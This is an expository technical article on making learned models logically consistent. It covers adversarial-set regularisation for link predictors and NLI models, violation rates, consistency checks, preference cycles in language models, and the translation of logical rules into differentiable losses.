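# Enforcing Logical Consistency in Learned Models by Searching for Inputs That Violate It

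## How a model trained on consistent data can contradict itself

A machine-learning model is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true at once. Models that learn from examples are often inconsistent. For example, a model may give high scores to "a cat is a feline" and "a feline is an animal" but a low score to "a cat is an animal", although the third statement follows from the other two. Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, used this example to motivate a new training method. They write the logical rule as a penalty, search for inputs on which the model breaks it most, and train the model on those inputs. Researchers have since applied the idea to models that compare sentences and to large language models.

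A model can violate a logical rule even when every fact in its training data agrees with the rule and the model reproduces all of those facts. The violations occur on combinations that the data left out. They arise from the arithmetic of scoring and training, which is easiest to see in the kind of model that Minervini and colleagues worked with.

### One fact at a time

A link predictor fills gaps in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives (LeonardNimoy, played, Spock) as an example. The model scores whether a relation holds between two entities, so that the likeliest missing facts rank highest. Freebase, a graph with some 637 million facts about 40 million entities, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Its entities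 and relation types allow more than 10¹⁹ possible triples, so training covers almost none of the triples that someone might later ask the model about.

Neural link predictors have two layers. The encoding layer turns each entity into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers. The scoring layer takes two embeddings and returns one score for one relation. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, proposed a very simple scoring layer, DistMult. It gives each relation a vector θ as long as the embeddings, multiplies the three vectors position by position, and adds up the products:

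score(h₁, h₂) = Σᵢ θᵢ · h₁ᵢ · h₂ᵢ

Here h₁ is the subject's embedding and h₂ the object's. Suppose the vectors are only two numbers long, with θ = (2, 3) for is-a, and embeddings (1, 0) for cat, (0.9, 0.8) for feline and (0.1, 1) for animal. Then:

- is-a(cat, feline) = 2 × 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0 × 0.8 = 1.8
- is-a(feline, animal) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.58
- is-a(cat, animal) = 2 × 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0 × 1 = 0.2

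Feline overlaps with cat in the first position and with animal in the second. Cat and animal hardly overlap at all.

Now suppose the training graph contains the first two facts but not the third. The data loss is the ordinary training loss on known facts. In this example, it is the sum of max(0, 1 − y × score) over the triples, where y is 1 for a true triple and −1 for a false one. Both known facts score above 1, so their terms are zero and training has nothing to correct. Each term depends on the score of only one triple, so no term grows when the three scores are inconsistent.

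If a knowledge graph is incomplete, the data loss can even train a model to violate transitivity when the graph itself never does. A knowledge graph usually records only true facts, so the training procedure makes false ones by replacing the subject or object of a true fact with another entity. Replacing feline with animal in (cat, is-a, feline) gives (cat, is-a, animal). If the graph omits that triple, the procedure labels it false. The loss on it is then 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and it falls only as the score drops towards −1. Any one triple comes up rarely, because Yang and colleagues drew two false triples for each true one from as many as 40,943 entities.

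DistMult is easy to compute by hand but a poor match for is-a, because multiplication ignores order and "a feline is a cat" gets the same 1.8 as "a cat is a feline". If cats and dogs are both animals, this symmetry implies that animals are also dogs, and by transitivity that cats are dogs. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, tried DistMult on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric relation and one antisymmetric relation, which never holds in both directions. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly. Their model, ComplEx, builds embeddings from complex numbers, which makes the score depend on the order of subject and object. ComplEx can therefore represent is-a properly, but it also scores each triple separately.

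### The rule is in the data but not in the loss

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether a large enough model would learn the rule from data that obey it, using artificial worlds where they could control the rule exactly. One world has 1,024 states and two actions, left and right, each of which undoes the other. If left leads from state 1 to state 2, right must lead from 2 back to 1. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on 95% of the moves and withheld the other 5%, which followed from the rest.

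Transformers trained to predict the next state reproduced 100% of the moves they had seen but predicted 0.4% of the withheld moves correctly, no better than chance. Widening the network to about 17 times as many parameters did not help, nor did using a world of 8,192 states or doubling the training time.

Training on the same data with a different objective did help. Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, so that the model had to predict where two moves in a row would lead, and accuracy on withheld moves rose to 97% in the largest world. The data had already contained enough information to determine the answers, but the first objective did not require the model to use it. The new objective, however, failed completely on worlds where repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Unlike the remedy Minervini and colleagues proposed, it changes the prediction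 task and never states the rule.

Language models have the same gap. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the usual training loss, which rewards a model for predicting the next token (roughly, the next word), as a logical formula. The formula says that every token in the text is correct in its position, but it contains no rule of the form "if the model accepts this, it must accept that". A well-known symptom is the reversal curse, described in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

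A model trained on consistent data will not necessarily contradict itself. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of BERT, a language model from 2018, indicate that it learns to some extent that is-a is transitive. A model can learn part of a rule because the rule happens to be an easy way to fit the data, but the ordinary loss does not measure whether it has.

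### Pairs of sentences

The method's other early testing ground was natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 labelled pairs by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking for new sentences to go with it. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave one example per label:

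- Entailment (definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, and returns three probabilities that add up to 1. Its data loss has the same structure as a link predictor's, with one term for each labelled pair.

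Workers also wrote hypotheses for a given caption without labeling the same two sentences in reverse order. Contradiction is symmetric, so if the sentence about the couch contradicts the one about the field, the reverse must also hold. A model can get every label in the corpus right without being tested on this symmetry.

### Rules

A rule, or clause, is a statement of the form "if the body holds, the head holds", meant to be true for all values of its variables. The body consists of one or more atoms. An atom is one elementary statement that the model can score, such as is-a(cat, feline). The head, in the rules that matter here, is a single atom or its negation. Three kinds come up again and again:

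| Kind | Body | Head | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | contradicts(X₁, X₂) | contradicts(X₂, X₁) | Contradiction works both ways |
| Implication | capital(X₁, X₂) | contains(X₁, X₂) | A country contains its capital |
| Transitivity | is-a(X₁, X₂) and is-a(X₂, X₃) | is-a(X₁, X₃) | A cat is a feline, a feline is an animal, so a cat is an animal |

A model breaks a rule when it accepts the body and rejects the head. If it rejects the body, it satisfies the rule whether or not it accepts the head.

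The training procedure takes the rule as given, but some rules are more reliable than others. Contradiction is symmetric by definition. On Freebase, however, Minervini and colleagues also used the rule that people speak the official language of their country of nationality, and many people do not. Trouillon and colleagues similarly warn that John may be born in Athens, a city in Greece, without having Greek nationality. The procedure will enforce such rules even on the exceptions.

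### Adversarial inputs that need no label

People usually associate the word "adversarial" with altered images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the model's loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, though a person could still read them easily. Because the digit has not changed, the original label still applies, and training can use the altered image as a new labelled example. This reduced the error rate on altered images to 17.9%. The method needs a labelled original and assumes that a small change does not affect the label.

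Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, use three sentences to illustrate how inputs can expose a broken rule: "The girl plays with a red ball", "The girl plays with a ball" and "The girl plays". Suppose a model predicts that the first entails the second and the second entails the third, but that the first does not entail the third. These answers conflict, so we know at least one is wrong without having labels for any of the pairs or even reading the sentences.

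The search can therefore cover inputs that nobody has labelled. However, a conflict does not show which answer is wrong. Raising the model's belief in the last entailment removes the conflict, but so does lowering its belief in either of the others. Identifying the correct change requires a label or some other outside knowledge, which is one reason the procedure keeps the data loss alongside the penalty.

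### The loop and the objective

Training repeats three steps:

1. Score the violation. An inconsistency loss turns the rule into a number, which is zero when the model's outputs obey the rule on the given inputs and grows with the violation.
2. Search for the worst case. The adversary, which is simply the searching part of the procedure, looks for an adversarial set: an assignment of inputs to all the variables of the rule, chosen to make the inconsistency loss as large as possible. Depending on the version, it searches among embeddings or among real sentences.
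3. Update the model. Gradient descent changes the parameters so as to lower the data loss and the inconsistency loss on that set together.

Then the search runs again, because the update has changed the model and the old worst case may no longer be the worst. Written as one objective over the model's parameters, the procedure is:

minimise [ data loss + λ × max over S of inconsistency loss(S) ]

S is an adversarial set. The weight λ sets how much the rule counts relative to the data, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Minervini and colleagues, who wrote the weight as α, tried values from 1 to 10,000 in their experiments on real knowledge graphs. This is minimax training, because the adversary changes inputs to raise a loss while the model changes parameters to lower it. With several rules, each gets its own search and penalty.

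The 2017 method defines its adversarial objective on sets of inputs, whereas earlier adversarial training mostly used single examples. For transitivity, the adversary picks three inputs at once, and the model scores the first with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the third. The method adds a term missing from the data loss, which contains all three scores and grows when they violate transitivity.

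Methods before 2017 already penalized models for breaking rules, but they computed the penalties on actual entities drawn from the data, often at random. Minervini and colleagues objected that a random choice may already satisfy the rule and so teach the model nothing. Checking every case is impractical, because a single transitivity rule has about 69 trillion possible assignments over the 40,943 entities of WN18, a standard test graph drawn from the dictionary database WordNet. Their method therefore searches for violations. Its main practical weakness is that the search may miss the largest violation, which the formula requires, so the model trains on the largest one found.

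## How often models contradict themselves on new combinations of inputs

A violation rate measures how often a model breaks a rule, and computing it requires no labeled data. It is the share of cases in which the model rejects the rule's head, out of all the cases in which it accepts the body. For the symmetry of contradiction, the test swaps the sentences in every pair that the model calls a contradiction and counts how often the label changes.

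In 2018, Minervini and Riedel tested whether three neural networks would still label a pair of sentences a contradiction after the sentences were swapped. The networks had been trained on SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs that Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions. One network, ESIM, labeled 177,950 of the training pairs as contradictions but gave 17,518 of them a different label when the sentences were swapped, a violation rate of 9.84%. The rate was 16.70% for DAM and 46.17% for cBiLSTM.

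The networks had trained on these pairs in only one order, because SNLI has no labels for the reversed pairs (Minervini and Riedel had to label reversed test pairs by hand). The body of the rule therefore concerned a pair that the network had seen, and the head concerned the reversed pair, which it had not seen.

| Network | Accuracy on SNLI test pairs | Contradictions that changed label when reversed | All pairs whose two labels conflict |
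|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% | 46.17% | 25.2% |
| DAM | 86.29% | 16.70% | 12.7% |
| ESIM | 87.25% | 9.84% | 7.5% |

The last column also counts the pairs that went from entailment or neutral to contradiction, which breaks symmetry too, and divides the total by all 549,367 pairs in the training set. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) calls a rate over all cases "global" and a rate over cases where the rule's body holds "conditional". It recommends reporting both, because a model can lower its global rate by accepting the body less often.

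Rates also depend heavily on the inputs. Li and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs of photo captions and tested BERT, which was more accurate on SNLI than any of the three older networks. BERT's global rate for symmetry was 18.6% and its conditional rate was 60.3%. They counted a pair whenever BERT labeled either order "contradiction", and by that count ESIM's rate on the training pairs would be about 20%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the captions, which were not written as pairs.

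Neither rate measures accuracy. Minervini and Riedel used five rules: every sentence entails itself, entailment is transitive, and three more that together make contradiction symmetric. A model that labeled every pair "entailment" would satisfy all five without using their content, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

### Sampled cases and searched cases

All of these rates come from sampled inputs, so they estimate how common violations are on inputs of that kind, but the worst violation may be too rare to appear in a sample. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) mostly sampled inputs but sometimes searched for violations, so their results show the difference between the two methods.

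Consistency checks can find errors in models whose answers people cannot grade. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, so nobody can say whether its evaluation of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board does not change the game. If Leela's evaluation changes after the rotation, at least one of the two evaluations is wrong.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board shifted the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Fluri and colleagues then let Leela examine four times as many continuations per position, and compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which evolves positions towards larger inconsistencies:

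| Method | Shift above 0.05 | Shift above 0.5 | Shift above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic search, first run | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.09% |

The search found nine times as many of the largest failures as random sampling did, but fewer small ones. Because the algorithm chose the positions, its 0.09% figure does not estimate how often Leela blunders. A second run found a shift larger than 1, which random sampling never did.

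The same thing happened with a BERT model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but when Fluri and colleagues reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

They also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. Its probabilities for an event happening and not happening should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Prompting it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Good results on one rule are therefore weak evidence about another, and a search that finds no violations does not prove that a model is consistent.

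### More rules and newer models

Transitivity in NLI is really four rules, which Li and colleagues set out for any three sentences P, H and Z:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

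The third is the least obvious. If P contradicted Z, then Z would be false whenever P is true. Since H entails Z, H would be false too. P would then contradict H, so P and H could not be neutral.

Li and colleagues illustrate the second rule with "John is on a train to Berlin", "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin". BERT broke that rule in about 46% of the triples that met its condition. Across all four rules, its violation rate was only about 15%, probably because the last two rules exclude just one of three labels and are easy to satisfy.

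Earlier tests on existing NLI datasets covered variations of only two of the four. *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels* (Wu and Last, 2025) tests all four by replacing words with their antonyms to make new sentences, and finds violations in state-of-the-art NLI models.

General-purpose language models have a similar problem when someone rewords a question. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. One family states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The reformulations:

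- replace the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining);
- ask whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet;
- ask whether the ground is not wet, so that the right answer becomes "no";
- put the question in the passive.

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. If its errors had been independent and equally rare on every version, that figure would have been about 95%. Its accuracy was 98.7% on passives, 84.6% on double negation and 72.4% on contrapositives. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, got all five versions right in 96.9% of families.

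More reasoning did not always help. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini rose to 85.4%, while the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% of families on nested negation but fell from 92% to 20% on questions with "all" and "some", because it answered "cannot be determined" to nearly half of those questions and was wrong every time.

That collapse shows a weakness in the measure. Gu and Chen's "family consistency" requires five correct answers, so it depends on labels and does not measure how often a model contradicts itself. A model that answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions would not contradict itself, but it would count as inconsistent because its answers were wrong. Some reformulations also do not quite match their names. For example, the "contrapositive" of whether cats are mammals asks whether someone who denied it would be incorrect. The gap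 between 98.9% and 60.3% is real, but the breakdown by logical operation is less certain.

### Cycles in preferences

Transitivity also applies to preferences, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, the three choices form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) has language models choose between films and compares how often their choices form cycles with the rates expected from coin tosses and from a single ranking plus random error.

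Published rates vary widely. *Utility Engineering* (2025) drew random triples of outcomes and found that preference cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% for the largest. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) had language models judge which of two long answers to a question was better, and found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

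Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B beats both A and C, the rule does not apply and the triple is not counted. Every cycle is testable, but only about a third of consistent triples are if the order of comparison is random. A rate of 15.3% of testable triples would then correspond to about 6% of all triples.

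Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, covering all 21 pairs of seven principles such as loyalty, fairness and physical care. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models. They ran the models without reasoning and read the probability of each answer directly, so the results had no sampling error.

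In 36 of the 60 sets, the favoured answers fit a single ranking of the seven principles. If the answers were chosen by coin toss, about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. But only 8 sets fit a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which violation came first changed the ranking or the cycles.

### Noise or structure

A model can have a perfectly good ranking and still produce cycles. The standard way to describe this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a hidden score r and makes choices random:

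P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A, B and C score 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A beats B 52.5% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 55% of the time. If each pair is compared once, the three results form a cycle 24.8% of the time, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, they form a cycle 2.8% of the time.

One view is that cycles are mostly noise around a single ranking, and that the remedy is to average more answers or discount unreliable ones. *Utility Engineering* fits one utility function to each model's choices and finds that the fit improves with scale. *Who can we trust?* (2026) treats cycles among judge models as a reliability problem and estimates how far to trust each judge's comparisons. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from studies of people, whose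 violations cluster among options of nearly equal value and are rarely gross once researchers account for noise.

Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus independent noise. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this requirement on seven open-weight models. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger and which isotope lives longer. They then measured how far the A-over-C percentage fell below the required minimum and simulated how large a shortfall noise alone would produce.

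The real shortfalls were larger in nearly all cases. They remained significant when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

They attribute the cycles to the model switching between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time each. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, and averaging more answers makes the cycle clearer. They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings plus some random choice. On pairs withheld from fitting, it usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the isotopes.

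The evidence against a single ranking with independent noise is strong, but Wasson and colleagues' results suggest that the evidence for several rankings is weaker. Only 13 of their 60 sets were compatible with any mixture of rankings, which is fewer than the number that fit a single ranking. After they averaged each model's choices over severity levels and presentation orders, four of the five models passed both tests, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate rankings. Chawla and colleagues' mixture has no term for wording or order, so some of its "rankings" may come from pooling different prompts. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

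Structure also does not have to reflect values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern "structured confusion", meaning that the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, but only some of the time.

Two other studies tested for noise directly. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same forecasting question four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large disagreements between paraphrases. Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each of 300 questions about what a described customer would pay. For example, a customer who would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, when both cost $300, should prefer the second until its price rises by $60. Ford and colleagues asked for the two valuations and the price change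 separately. For five of the six models, no set of dollar values fitted the average answers in any of the nine groups of questions. For the sixth model, no set fitted in four of the groups.

Those inconsistencies were often modest. The best-fitting values were off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored different offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of cases, depending on the model. People's valuations also change with the question, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether language models are less consistent than people.

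### When the rule is the wrong demand

A violation is a mistake only if the rule is true of the task. City populations have one correct order, so any cycle among them contains an error. In NLI, the rule that contradiction is symmetric is almost as reliable, but it depends on what the labels mean. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (2026) quotes the definition of contradiction from MultiNLI, a later corpus modelled on SNLI, under which the hypothesis is "necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise is true". If the hypothesis is necessarily false, the two sentences cannot both be true, so they contradict each other in either order. If it is only inappropriate, the relation may not hold when the sentences are swapped.

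The main argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump, which Wasson and colleagues recount. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade around the cycle and end up with the original item and less money. This counts against cyclic preferences in a single agent that acts on them.

The case for removing cycles is weaker when the choices combine several standards. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models in pairs by majority vote across metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. Each metric ranks the models consistently, but the majority votes formed cycles, including one among versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. The analysis looked for any three metrics that produced a cycle, so it shows that cycles are easy to find rather than how often a typical choice of metrics gives one. The cycles did not come from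 an error in any metric, and removing a cycle would mean overruling the majority on at least one pair of models.

The same can happen when a language model learns from many people's preferences. The usual reward model is a Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent a cycle, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out. If the population's majority preferences form a cycle, training fits a ranking that gets at least one of them wrong. Some newer preference models can represent cycles because they score pairs of responses instead of single responses.

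Wasson and colleagues conclude that what to require of a model depends on where it is deployed. A system that follows a fixed protocol in high-stakes decisions should apply one ranking decisively. For a model that serves people with different moral commitments, they suggest testing for a mixture of rankings.

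## Turning a logical rule into a loss

Gradient descent needs a number that changes gradually with the model's outputs, but a model either obeys a rule or breaks it. The usual way to get such a number starts from the truth table. If true is 1 and false is 0, the rule "if the body holds, the head holds" fails only when the body is 1 and the head is 0, which is also the only case where the body's value exceeds the head's. The rule is therefore equivalent to the inequality body ≤ head, which still makes sense when the model gives the body a value of 0.8 instead of 1.

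The inconsistency loss is the amount by which the inequality fails:

inconsistency loss = max(0, body score − head score)

Researchers call this function a hinge because its graph is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line. If a model gives 0.9 to capital(France, Paris) and 0.6 to contains(France, Paris), the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero whenever the head scores at least as high as the body, whether both scores are high or both are low.

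### Three versions of "and"

Transitivity has two atoms in its body, so the hinge needs a single score for "a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal". A t-norm provides this score by extending "and" from true and false to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. T-norms come from fuzzy logic, the study of statements that can be partly true. The order and grouping of a t-norm's inputs must not affect the result, raising an input must never lower the result, and combining any number with 1 must return that number. Many functions meet these conditions, and *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) studies how a large collection of them behave in training.

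Suppose a model gives 0.9 to is-a(cat, feline), 0.8 to is-a(feline, animal) and only 0.3 to is-a(cat, animal). The three best-known t-norms give:

| T-norm | "a and b" | Body score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (minimum) | min(a, b) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Product | a × b | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The Gödel loss is never smaller than the product loss, which is never smaller than the Łukasiewicz loss. This order follows from the probability that both atoms are true, which is at most the smaller of their probabilities, at least a + b − 1, and equal to their product if the atoms are independent. The Łukasiewicz loss is therefore positive only when the three numbers cannot all be correct probabilities, however the atoms are related.

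That makes it lenient about yes-or-no answers. Suppose the two conditions in the body score 0.7 each, the head scores 0.49, and the model accepts anything above 0.5. It then accepts the body and rejects the head, which counts towards its violation rate. The product and Łukasiewicz losses are both zero, while the Gödel loss is 0.21. But the scores are coherent as probabilities, since two steps that are each 70% likely can lead to a conclusion that is 49% likely. The Gödel loss therefore suits a model whose yes-or-no answers must be consistent, and the Łukasiewicz loss suits one whose probabilities must be consistent.

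The minimum also works on the unbounded scores of a link predictor. In the earlier DistMult example, the body atoms scored 1.8 and 2.58 and the head scored 0.2, so the Gödel loss is the lower body score minus the head score, 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Multiplication fails on such scores because two firmly rejected atoms, each scoring −2, would give the body a score of 4. According to Li and colleagues, Minervini and Riedel used the Gödel t-norm in their work on sentence pairs.

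Li and colleagues themselves chose the product, but they compare body and head by their ratio instead of their difference. In their version, an implication is as true as the head divided by the body, up to a maximum of 1. For the cat example that is 0.3 / 0.72 = 0.42. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number:

max(0, log 0.9 + log 0.8 − log 0.3) = 0.875

This form puts rules and labels on the same scale. A labelled example is a rule whose body is always true ("whatever else holds, this pair is an entailment"). The formula for it reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, which is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers on labelled data.

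A drawback of this loss is that it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, not on their size. For the rule that contradiction is symmetric, the loss is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to "contradiction" in the two sentence orders. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 1.10. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.003 produce the same loss, even though a contradiction is then very unlikely in both orders according to the model.

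### DL2: sums and products of comparisons

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built a more general translator. DL2 accepts any combination of comparisons between numbers that a network computes, and turns it into a loss piece by piece:

- "t is at most u" becomes the hinge max(0, t − u).
- "A and B" becomes the loss of A plus the loss of B.
- "A or B" becomes the loss of A times the loss of B.
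- "Not" moves inwards until it reaches a comparison and reverses it, so "not (t is at most u)" becomes "u is less than t".

A strict comparison such as "less than" also adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are exactly equal.

Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. No term can be negative, so a sum is zero only if all its terms are zero, while a product is zero if any factor is. The t-norm losses have no such guarantee about verdicts, as the scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.49 showed.

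To use DL2 on transitivity, we first have to decide what counts as accepting an atom. With a threshold of 0.5, "if both body atoms reach 0.5, the head reaches 0.5" is the same as "the first atom is below 0.5, or the second is below 0.5, or the head is at least 0.5". In the cat example, these three conditions fail by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is their product:

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024

DL2 can also express the Gödel hinge, because the two sides of a comparison may be any functions of the outputs. It translates the constraint "the smaller body score is at most the head score" to max(0, 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.50. The same English sentence can therefore be written as two constraints with very different losses, and the guarantee applies only to the constraint as written.

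### Which outputs the loss changes

The gradient shows how fast the loss rises with each output. In the table below, training lowers outputs with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one. The last column gives the result of making these changes in tiny steps until the loss reaches zero, as if training could move the three outputs independently.

| Loss | Gradient on is-a(cat, feline) | Gradient on is-a(feline, animal) | Gradient on is-a(cat, animal) | The three scores at zero loss |
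|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel hinge | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.90, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Product hinge | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.76, 0.64, 0.49 |
| Łukasiewicz hinge | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.77, 0.67, 0.43 |
| Log-product | 1.11 | 1.25 | −3.33 | 0.79, 0.67, 0.53 |
| DL2, threshold 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.85, 0.72, 0.50 |

The Gödel hinge changes only the scores of the weaker body atom and the head, which meet at their midpoint. The product and Łukasiewicz hinges change all three scores but stop while the model still rejects the head. DL2 changes the score closest to its threshold the most, here the head's, because each atom's gradient is the product of the other two atoms' failures.

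These gradients apply to probabilities, but a network computes an unbounded raw score and converts it into a probability p, which multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). That factor is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the model is much more confident in its mistake and gives the head 0.01 instead of 0.3. Measured on the raw scores, the Gödel hinge pushes the 0.8 atom down with a strength of 0.16 and the head up with a strength of 0.01, so it lowers a true statement sixteen times as hard as it raises the wrongly rejected head. The log-product form does the reverse, raising the head with a strength of 0.99 and lowering the body atoms with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. The logarithm therefore matters most when the model is confidently wrong about the head.

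A loss can also have zero gradient where the model breaks the constraint. Fischer and colleagues give an example from probabilistic soft logic, an earlier system that uses the Łukasiewicz t-norm. The constraint is that two numbers must both equal 1, and the search starts with both at 0.2. The system measures how true the constraint is with max(0, 0.2 + 0.2 − 1), which is 0 and stays 0 after any small change to either number. The loss is 1 minus this value, so it is also flat, and gradient descent cannot change either number. DL2 instead adds the two distances from 1, which gives a loss of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and a gradient of −1 for each number.

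In a rule's body, the same flat region doesn't harm the model's update, because when the two body atoms add up to less than 1, the Łukasiewicz body score is 0 and there is no violation to correct. But it does hinder the adversary, which has to move from inputs that satisfy the rule to inputs that violate it. All five losses are flat wherever the model satisfies the rule, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. One fix is to have the adversary maximise the body score minus the head score without clipping the difference at zero, but the Łukasiewicz body score still stays flat until its atoms add up to more than 1.

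### What comparisons of these losses found

Every translation of a logical rule into a loss gives up something. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues recount a proof that no version of "and" can have all three of the following properties: "A and A" equals A, grouping does not matter, and the result always responds to both inputs. The minimum does not always respond to both inputs, since 0.1 combined with 0.2 scores the same as 0.1 combined with 1. The product fails to keep "A and A" equal to A, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64, so writing a condition twice changes the loss. Translations became so numerous, and differed so much in rigour, that *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common language to make them comparable.

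Van Krieken and colleagues tested fuzzy logics on handwritten digit recognition with only 1% of the images labelled. They applied rules such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit" to the unlabelled images. Without rules, the network recognised 95.2% of test digits. With rules built entirely from product operators, it recognised 96.5%, against 95.3% for Gödel operators and 94.9% for Łukasiewicz operators. The product rules had ten times the weight of the others, so the comparison is not quite equal. The largest gains came from mixtures of operators that no longer satisfy the usual laws of logic.

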